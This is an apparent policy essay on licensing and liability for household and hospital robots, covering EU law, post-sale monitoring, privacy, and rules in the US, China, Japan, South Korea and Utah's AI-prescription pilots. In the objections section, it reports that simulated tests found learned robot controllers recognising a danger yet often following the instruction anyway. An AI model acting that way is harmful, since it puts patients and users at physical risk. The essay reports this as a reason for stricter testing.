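The definition of "substantial modification" may also decide which directive applies. Suppose two identical robots are sold, one in November 2026 and the other a month later, after the new directive began to apply. Both receive the same update in 2027 and injure their owners. The second owner can rely on the new directive, but the first probably has to use the 1985 one unless the update was a substantial modification that made her robot a new product. Courts have not yet settled this question.

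### When a remote operator causes the injury

It is unclear whether the directive applies when an employee of the maker, steering the robot through a headset, pours boiling water over the owner's hand. The directive does not cover services as such, but it covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Remote operation arguably qualifies if the robot can pour water only with an operator's help. But the directive's examples, such as traffic data for a navigation system, are all automated, so a court could decide that operation by a person does not qualify.

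Liability for a remote operator's mistake depends more on its cause than on what it is called. If the video lagged by half a second, the link was defective and the maker is liable even if it was not at fault. A robot that becomes dangerous when its internet connection drops can also be defective, even though the maker is not responsible for the internet provider. If the operator was looking at his phone, it is harder to call the robot defective. The owner can then sue under national law, which often makes employers liable for their employees' carelessness, but would normally have to prove that the operator was careless.

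She could also argue that the robot should have overridden the operator's command. A force or speed limit can apply to human commands as well as to the learned controller, and a robot without one may be defective whoever was steering it. Another person's contribution to an accident does not reduce the maker's liability for a defect. The same rule applies if a hacker exploits a weakness that made the robot less safe than the public could expect.

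An injured patient or nurse in the hospital has the same rights, but the hospital cannot use the directive to claim for damage to its own equipment. If the hospital substantially modifies the robots without the maker's consent and then puts them into service, it can become liable as a manufacturer.

### Can monitoring replace approval before sale?

Supporters of lighter regulation can make a good case for monitoring robots after sale. Tests before sale cover only a sample of situations, while robots in use operate in real homes every day. Makers can correct robots overnight, and liability gives them a reason to do so. An authority could therefore let robots onto the market sooner and intervene when problems appear.

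A simple calculation shows where this works. If a maker needs *k* reports to recognise a pattern and hears about a fraction *p* of harmful events, the average number of events before it recognises the pattern is

*k* / *p*

If a maker needs three reports to notice a harm, and one event in ten is reported, about 30 events will occur before the maker notices. A rarer harm takes longer to notice, but the number of events is the same.

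If 1,000 robots each do ten chores a day and break a plate once in every 1,000 chores, they break ten plates a day. The maker therefore sees the pattern after three days, sends a correction and pays for 30 plates. Monitoring is better than a long examination before sale in this case, because the examination would cost more than the plates.

If the same robots each help someone out of a chair five times a day and drop someone once in every 100,000 attempts, a drop occurs every 20 days. Thirty drops take 600 days, during which the maker releases about 20 updates. People are more likely to report a broken hip than a broken plate, but even if every victim reports, the maker receives three reports only after 60 days and three injuries. Those drops may involve different versions of the controller, and rolling back an update can't undo the injuries.

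Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the harm. If a robot leaves medicine within a baby's reach and the baby doesn't touch it, no one files a report. Someone who gradually loses leg strength because a robot does too much of the work may never connect the weakness to the robot.

Tests before sale cannot measure how often very rare failures happen, because counting enough of them would take years. But an examiner can check before anyone is hurt whether the robot limits how hard it pulls and whether it lowers a person safely when a sensor fails. For rare and severe harms, approval has to rely mainly on this evidence about the design.

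A staged release is a useful addition. If 50 robots receive an update a week before the rest, they make 1,750 lifts in that week. The chance of at least one drop in those lifts is 97 per cent if the new version drops a person once in 500 lifts, but less than 2 per cent if it does so once in 100,000.

Near misses can provide an earlier warning than injuries. If the safety monitor has to catch a slipping patient 100 times for every patient who falls, a rise in catches will appear long before a rise in injuries. But the maker first has to establish that catches and injuries are linked, and an update could change that link. The maker also has to record what happened around each catch, usually on camera.

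### Recording inside homes and wards

A home robot that records throughout two hours of work a day films about 730 hours a year. The recordings show visitors, children and carers who never agreed to the purchase. Recordings made on a hospital ward show patients being washed or dressed, and nurses may worry that managers will use the footage to judge their work.

In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers hired to label training data had shared pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, in online groups. The people in the test homes had agreed to send data to the company to improve the vacuum, but not to have their pictures shared online.

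The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, requires a legal basis for such recordings and limits them to what is necessary for their purpose. Health data have stricter protection. An owner who films her own kitchen for private purposes is largely exempt, but a maker that collects the images is not. A leak by itself gives no claim under the product liability directive, which excludes privacy infringements, so the victim has to seek compensation under the GDPR or national law.

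The maker sometimes needs sensitive data to make the robot safer. For example, it must know which users have one weak leg to find out whether the chair skill fails more often for them. Since July 2026, the AI Act has allowed makers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The maker must delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not pass the data to other parties, which appears to rule out sending ward footage to an outside labelling company for this purpose.

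The robot can also record less. If it keeps only the 30 seconds around each intervention by its safety monitor, and the monitor intervenes five times a day, it saves two and a half minutes of video a day instead of two hours. A depth sensor could record how a person moved without showing her face. Both methods work well for falls and collisions, but neither would help with the medicine beside the baby. The monitor would not detect anything unusual in that movement, so the video would not be saved, and a depth image cannot show what is in the bottle.

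## Licensing, and the rules in the United States, China, Japan and South Korea

Once a robot is on sale, an authority can usually act against it only after finding a problem. A licensed activity needs the authority's permission before it starts, and that permission lasts only while the licence holder meets its conditions. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea do not appear to require a licence for a robot that does chores in its owner's home. But their rules already contain parts of a licensing system, and the US state of Utah is testing a more complete one on software that prescribes medicine.

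### What an authority can license

An authority can license a model of robot, an individual unit, an operator or a task. Road traffic law covers all four.

| What the authority licenses | Example from road traffic | For the example robot | After a monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Approval of a new type of car | Permission to sell this design to hospitals | The authority has to decide whether it is still the same model |
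| Unit | Registration and inspection of each car | A separate record for each of the hospital's ten robots | The record has to show which version each robot runs |
| Operator | Driving licence | Permission for the hospital to use robots near patients | Still valid, but staff may need new training |
| Task | Entitlement to drive a bus | Permission to help people out of chairs | Valid only if the new version passes the tests for that task |

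Updates affect an operator's licence least, because the hospital's staff and procedures stay the same when the controller changes. For the same reason, the licence provides little evidence about the controller. It makes sense for hospitals and for companies that steer robots remotely, but hardly for private owners, since someone who buys a robot for help getting out of a chair should not have to pass a test first.

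A task licence suits a general-purpose robot better because the authority can ignore towel folding and concentrate on the chair skill. But, as with certification per task, retraining the controller for one skill may alter another.

A licence can also carry conditions that a design certificate normally lacks, such as limiting the robot to one ward or to patients under 90 kg, or requiring a nurse in the room. The authority can grant a licence in stages and withdraw one stage without revoking the rest. California licenses self-driving cars this way, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public service. In October 2023, a car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and then pulled over, which is normally a safe response to a collision, but dragged her about six metres as it did so. Three weeks later the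 state suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let the company keep testing with safety drivers.

### The United States

No US federal agency checks the safety of a household robot before sale. The robot's radio needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission, but that process does not cover mechanical injuries. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which is responsible for most household goods, works mainly through hazard reports and recalls. It can also ban a product, ask a court to act against one that is imminently dangerous, or write a mandatory safety standard.

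The Commission has trouble using that last power. If a voluntary standard would reduce the risk adequately and makers are likely to follow it, the Commission must rely on that standard. Otherwise it must show that the benefits of its own rule bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that the rule is the least burdensome one that would work. The Commission has no mandatory standard specifically for household robots, so the maker of the example robot would not have to certify it as a robot or write the risk assessment that European law requires. The maker's main reason to write one would be the threat of lawsuits.

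The hospital has slightly more protection, because federal workplace rules generally require employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved. That approval covers shocks and fires, so it would not show whether the robot can hold a patient.

The most relevant voluntary standard written in the United States is UL 3300, for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. UL (2020), an American safety organisation, first issued it as an outline for its own examiners. The outline covered mobility, fire and shock hazards, types of user and the robot's surroundings. It has since become an American and Canadian national standard. UL Solutions, UL's testing company, offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482 (*Consumer and Commercial Robots*).

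The best-known certificate went to Tally, a robot from the American company Simbe that patrols shops and scans the shelves. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* reports that Simbe was the first company to receive independent safety certification from UL Solutions for an autonomous mobile robot for public use. The examiners tested Tally and its charging dock for fire and shock hazards and for safe movement. The certification is a useful precedent for machines that move among unpredictable shoppers. But Tally has no arms and does one job, so we can infer little from its certificate about how an examiner would treat a robot that carries kettles or pulls people to their feet.

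If most makers followed UL 3300 and it dealt adequately with the risks, the Commission could not replace it with a mandatory standard. The Commission could replace a weak voluntary standard, but it would first have to prove that the standard was weak, and the Commission has little accident data on household robots.

US lawmakers have paid attention to humanoids, but mostly for reasons other than household safety. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2026 that would stop the military from using Chinese robots. Such a ban concerns security and trade, and would give American buyers no information about whether a robot could fall on them.

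The closest thing to a robot licence is a resolution on commercial humanoid robots in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco. The county's supervisors approved it unanimously in August 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). It calls for permits, emergency kill switches, fire safety measures and data on lost jobs. Permit fees could pay for special equipment to fight battery fires. It is unclear whether the permits are compulsory yet, because a Californian county normally needs an ordinance rather than a resolution to impose a duty on businesses.

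A cleaning service like Tau's would presumably need such a permit to use humanoids in the county, while a family that bought the same robot for its own kitchen probably would not. Cutting the power to a robot that balances or holds people up is not safe, so the county would also need to specify what must happen after someone presses the kill switch on one.

### China

Mandatory national standards in China work much like a condition of approval, because companies may not make, import or sell products there that fail them. Recommended standards are voluntary unless a contract or another rule refers to them. China adopted ISO 13482 as a recommended standard in 2018, and makers can apply for a voluntary robot certification mark. Most of the humanoid robot rules reported in 2026 are still plans.

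| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Would it bind makers? |
|---|---|---|
| National version of ISO 13482 | In force since 2018–19 | No, it is a recommended standard |
| Initiative on companion humanoids, July | Issued by two industry bodies | No, it is voluntary |
| Standards for humanoids in substations and appliance factories, July | Proposed | Not as proposals |
| Guideline for at least 100 humanoid standards, August | Draft, with comments closed in September | Not by itself |
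| Nine mandatory humanoid standards, including one on ethics, December | Comments open on the plan to write them | Yes, once they are in force |

The August document comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028 and expects more than 200 companies to apply them. They would cover test methods, key technologies, platforms, uses and safety. The draft also proposes a common way to grade humanoids' abilities and a common system of unique identifiers.

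A capability grade could be useful for a robot that receives updates. If an update moved the example robot from a grade for carrying objects to one for supporting people, the new grade could trigger a new examination. That would work only if examiners regraded each version and the grade measured how safely the robot performs a task as well as whether it can.

Some of the planned standards apply to particular workplaces. Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, reports proposals for factories that make home appliances and for electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30 per cent of the inspection points. Certifying a robot for a substation is easier than certifying one for a home, because the equipment stays in place and there are no young children nearby.

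China has also started to identify individual robots. In June 2026 a platform opened in Beijing that can assign each humanoid an identity that lasts from manufacture to recycling, and its operators expect to add "ID cards" later, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). The platform resembles a vehicle register. Such a register does not test robots, but without one an authority would struggle to find the specific robots that need a correction, or to ban one damaged unit without banning the whole model.

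On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced nine mandatory standards for humanoids. The one on ethics drew the most attention. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists its main requirements. Whenever it is on, a robot would have to make clear that it is a robot, and it would need a single control that turns off its emotional mode. It would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence, and users would have to agree before any intimate physical contact. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier. The other eight cover subjects such as mechanical and electrical safety, chargers and data recording.

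The public could comment from 3 to 9 December. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the ministry was asking about the project to write the ethics standard, so the detailed text and its test methods are still to come. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard.

UBTech had more than 13,361 pre-orders for its U1 humanoid companion robots by early July, with deliveries due from September, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The company says the robots' language model recognises more than 20 emotions. It describes the robots as companions, "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

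The proposed rules are harder to apply to the example robot than to a companion robot. To help someone out of a chair, the robot may have to put an arm around her, which could count as intimate contact. Asking first is sensible, but a patient with dementia may agree without understanding the question, or pull away after agreeing. The standard would need to specify who can consent for her and what the robot should do if she changes her mind halfway up.

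The emotional off switch works only if the maker can separate emotional behaviour from the rest. This is easy if a separate program adds the friendly remarks. If one learned model chooses both the words and the movements, the switch may only hide the remarks, and the maker would have to show that the robot still warns the patient before it pulls. An examiner should therefore test the chair skill with the switch in both positions.

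The identifier would stay the same through all 120 monthly versions, so after an accident investigators could use it to identify the robot's body and maker, but not which version of the controller was running. For that, they would also need a reliable record of software versions. The planned standard on data recording might require one, but the ministry has not yet published the standard's content.

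### Japan and South Korea

Japan has the longest experience with certifying care robots. Its government funded research on their safety and a test centre in Tsukuba before ISO 13482 existed. In 2014, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization issued some of the first certificates under the standard. One went to Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with one half that detaches to become a wheelchair. Cyberdyne also received certification for a carers' version of HAL, a motorised suit that supports the wearer's movements.

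Certification under ISO 13482 is voluntary in Japan. The early certificates went to machines with one main job, whose makers could list the hazards in advance. The Resyone is a bed that turns into a wheelchair, and a carer decides when to convert it, so the examiner did not have to assess whether the machine would change shape at a good time. Timing would be one of the main questions in certifying the example robot's chair skill.

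Japan also has a standard for organisations that use robots, which became the basis of ISO 31101, published in 2023. A provider of robot services has to assess the risks at its own site, train its staff and deal with incidents. These requirements are close to an operator's licence, except that no authority grants one. The hospital could seek certification under ISO 31101 whatever the maker had done about ISO 13482. Much of the hospital's work would stay useful after an update, but it would still need to check whether the new version had created risks on its wards.

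Japan and South Korea have gone further with robots on pavements, where passers-by encounter machines they did not buy. Since April 2023, Japan has let small remotely operated delivery robots use pavements at up to 6 km/h if the operator notifies the local public safety commission beforehand. South Korea changed its law later that year, and outdoor mobile robots may now use pavements if they have passed a safety certification with 16 test items. Their operators must have insurance. The scheme is open to robots of up to 500 kg that travel no faster than 15 km/h.

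Japan therefore relies mainly on a duty placed on the operator, while South Korea also examines the robot. The Korean approach gives pedestrians better evidence that a robot is safe, because under Japan's scheme the operator of a badly designed robot can still file a correct notification. Both schemes are manageable because each covers one activity in one kind of place. A Korean certificate that a robot can cross a road safely would not help an examiner decide whether it could carry a bowl of soup indoors.

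South Korean makers can also have their robots tested in South Korea against the American standard, UL 3300. UL Solutions opened a laboratory in Seoul in August 2025 that focuses on this standard (The Robot Report, *UL Solutions opens 1st service robot testing lab*, 2025).

### The proposal to license AI like a clinician

The most developed proposal for licensing a machine that keeps gaining abilities comes from medicine. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) point out that most of the more than 1,000 AI tools cleared by the FDA have narrow, well-defined tasks, while generative models can do much more. One company may build such a model, another adapt it and a third add to it, so nobody is clearly accountable. Makers of general-purpose robots often divide the work in the same way.

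Bressman and his co-authors would license the software much as doctors and nurses are licensed. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would first take the equivalent of a national board examination. It would then work under supervision in accredited centres, as doctors do in residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.

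Each hospital could grant narrower permissions and withdraw them if local results were poor. The AI would take updated tests every year, and a licensing board could put it on probation, require a correction or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be legally responsible for a restricted system, and the developer for one that works more independently.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar system in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of an AI in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The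 licence would last one or two years.

Bressman and his co-authors propose that developers get a licence for the base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* That makes less sense for robots, because the same base model might control a heavy robot on wheels and a light one on legs, and only one of them might fall when a patient pulls on its arm. A robot's licence would have to cover the combination of model, body and task.

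### Staged permission in Utah

Utah has gone further than any of these proposals. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the physician Eric Bressman, lead author of the licensing proposal, as saying of the pilot that the state was "giving something that is not human a medical license".

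In October 2026 the company Nolla Health started a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne treatments that patients put on their skin. Patients with severe acne have to see a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from treatment plans that people have approved beforehand, and permission has three stages:

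1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

Nolla's own account differs in some details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as promising two doctors in the first stage and a monthly sample of 10 per cent in the third. To move up a stage, the AI has to reach 95 per cent agreement with doctors and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

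Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. If the true figure is 96 per cent, the system has about a 79 per cent chance of passing a test that requires at least 95 agreements in 100 cases. A system with a true figure of 90 per cent would have a 6 per cent chance. The test therefore separates good systems from bad ones fairly well, but it can't measure rare and serious mistakes.

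The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and two Nolla companies sets the other conditions. Permission lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. All parties must sign any change to the proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and it may not advertise the permission as a state endorsement.

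Other pilots have stricter thresholds. Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic is, in practice, licensed by task. It has to earn permission separately for each class of medicine, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains.

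There is little evidence yet on whether this works. After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first stage, in which a doctor approves every renewal. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. A clean safety record in the first stage is partly due to the doctors, just as a robot's clean record under a remote operator is little evidence of how safe its own controller is.

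### Staged permission for a robot that lifts patients

A hospital could adopt Utah's stages for the chair skill, but it would have to change what supervision means, because reviewing a video the next day is too late to prevent a fall. A doctor who reviews a prescription the next day can often still tell the patient to stop using the cream.

| Stage | Acne prescriptions | Possible version for the chair skill |
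|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A doctor approves each prescription | A physiotherapist approves each patient and stands close enough to catch her |
| Up to the 500th patient | A doctor reviews each prescription afterwards | A trained nurse stays in the room and can make the robot lower the patient |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a weekly sample | Nurses on the ward respond to calls, and a physiotherapist reviews a weekly sample |

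The threshold for lifts should also be much higher than the one for prescriptions. The hospital's ten robots would finish 500 lifts in less than two days, and even a perfect record would not rule out a rate of nearly two drops a day. The test should include many different patients, since lifting one cooperative man 500 times would prove little.

The hospital would get earlier evidence from supervisors' interventions than from falls. If the physiotherapist has to steady one patient in 50, the robot is not ready for the next stage, even if nobody has fallen. But each promotion removes the person whose interventions supplied this evidence. The hospital could keep a physiotherapist beside a random sample of patients in the later stages and compare intervention rates between stages.

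Granting permission for one group of tasks at a time would also work well for the robot. Doctronic has to prove itself on each class of medicine, and the robot could similarly start with firm armchairs, then move on to beds and then toilets. Utah's ban on disclaiming liability would also be useful, particularly in contracts for robots that hospitals rent.

Utah's waiver alone would not be enough for a robot that lifts patients. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. A robot that lifts patients is much more clearly a medical device, so a state could add stages and conditions to FDA approval but could not replace it.

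### Objections to licensing robots

An exam may not predict how a system behaves elsewhere. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, although its developer had reported good results. Bergman concludes that every hospital has to validate such a system on its own patients.

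Exams work for people partly because someone who has one ability tends to have related ones. A nurse who can explain why a dizzy patient should stay seated, for example, will usually keep the patient seated. The same can't be assumed of learned controllers, because most of the models in Chang and colleagues' simulated tests could identify a danger when asked but often tried to follow the instruction anyway. A robot's exam would therefore have to consist of doing the task, first with weighted dummies and then with volunteers, and most of the evidence would have to come from the supervised stage.

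Updates are a more basic problem, because they change the licensee. Nurses also change, but slowly and one at a time. The example robot would go through 12 versions between yearly exams and 24 during a two-year licence. If every update ended the licence, the robot might never leave the supervised stage, but a licence that stayed valid through updates would soon describe a controller that nobody uses.

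A workable compromise would keep the licence valid through updates of a type the authority has agreed to in advance, as in an FDA change control plan, provided the new version repeats the task tests. Any other update would return the chair skill to an earlier stage. Utah's rule that everyone must sign a change to the proposal is safer in theory, but with monthly updates the signatures would probably become a formality.

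When a board suspends a nurse's licence, her colleagues can take over her work, but suspending a software version removes the skill at once from every robot that runs it, including one in the home of a person who lives alone. Authorities may hesitate to suspend a skill on which thousands of people depend, so the licence should require the maker to keep an earlier approved version available or arrange other help.

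Licensing can also protect people and companies already in the market. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not automatically exempt from competition law. A board of nurses and physiotherapists might likewise be too harsh on robots that lift patients, although its members would know better than most people how patients fall.

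Utah has already had such a dispute. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board considered itself best placed to judge. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets.

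The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, is meant to limit the influence of existing professions. It would create a separate state board of clinicians and technologists, and require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. On a board of nine, four members could block a restriction. This would make it harder to pass rules that merely protect jobs, but also rules that respond to a real danger. Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the American trade union AFT, object that the bill would weaken protection for patients. Their jobs are at stake, but their objection is fair when applied to the two-thirds rule.

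Robot makers can also become protected incumbents. The three companies helping to draft China's ethics standard know what is technically possible, but they have a reason to prefer requirements that their own robots already meet. Strict evidence rules favour large companies even if nobody intends it. If a licence required 300,000 lifts without a drop, a company with ten robots might need 1,000 days to finish, while one with 1,000 robots could finish in ten. An authority could reduce this advantage by letting small makers start with few patients under close supervision and count those lifts towards wider permission.
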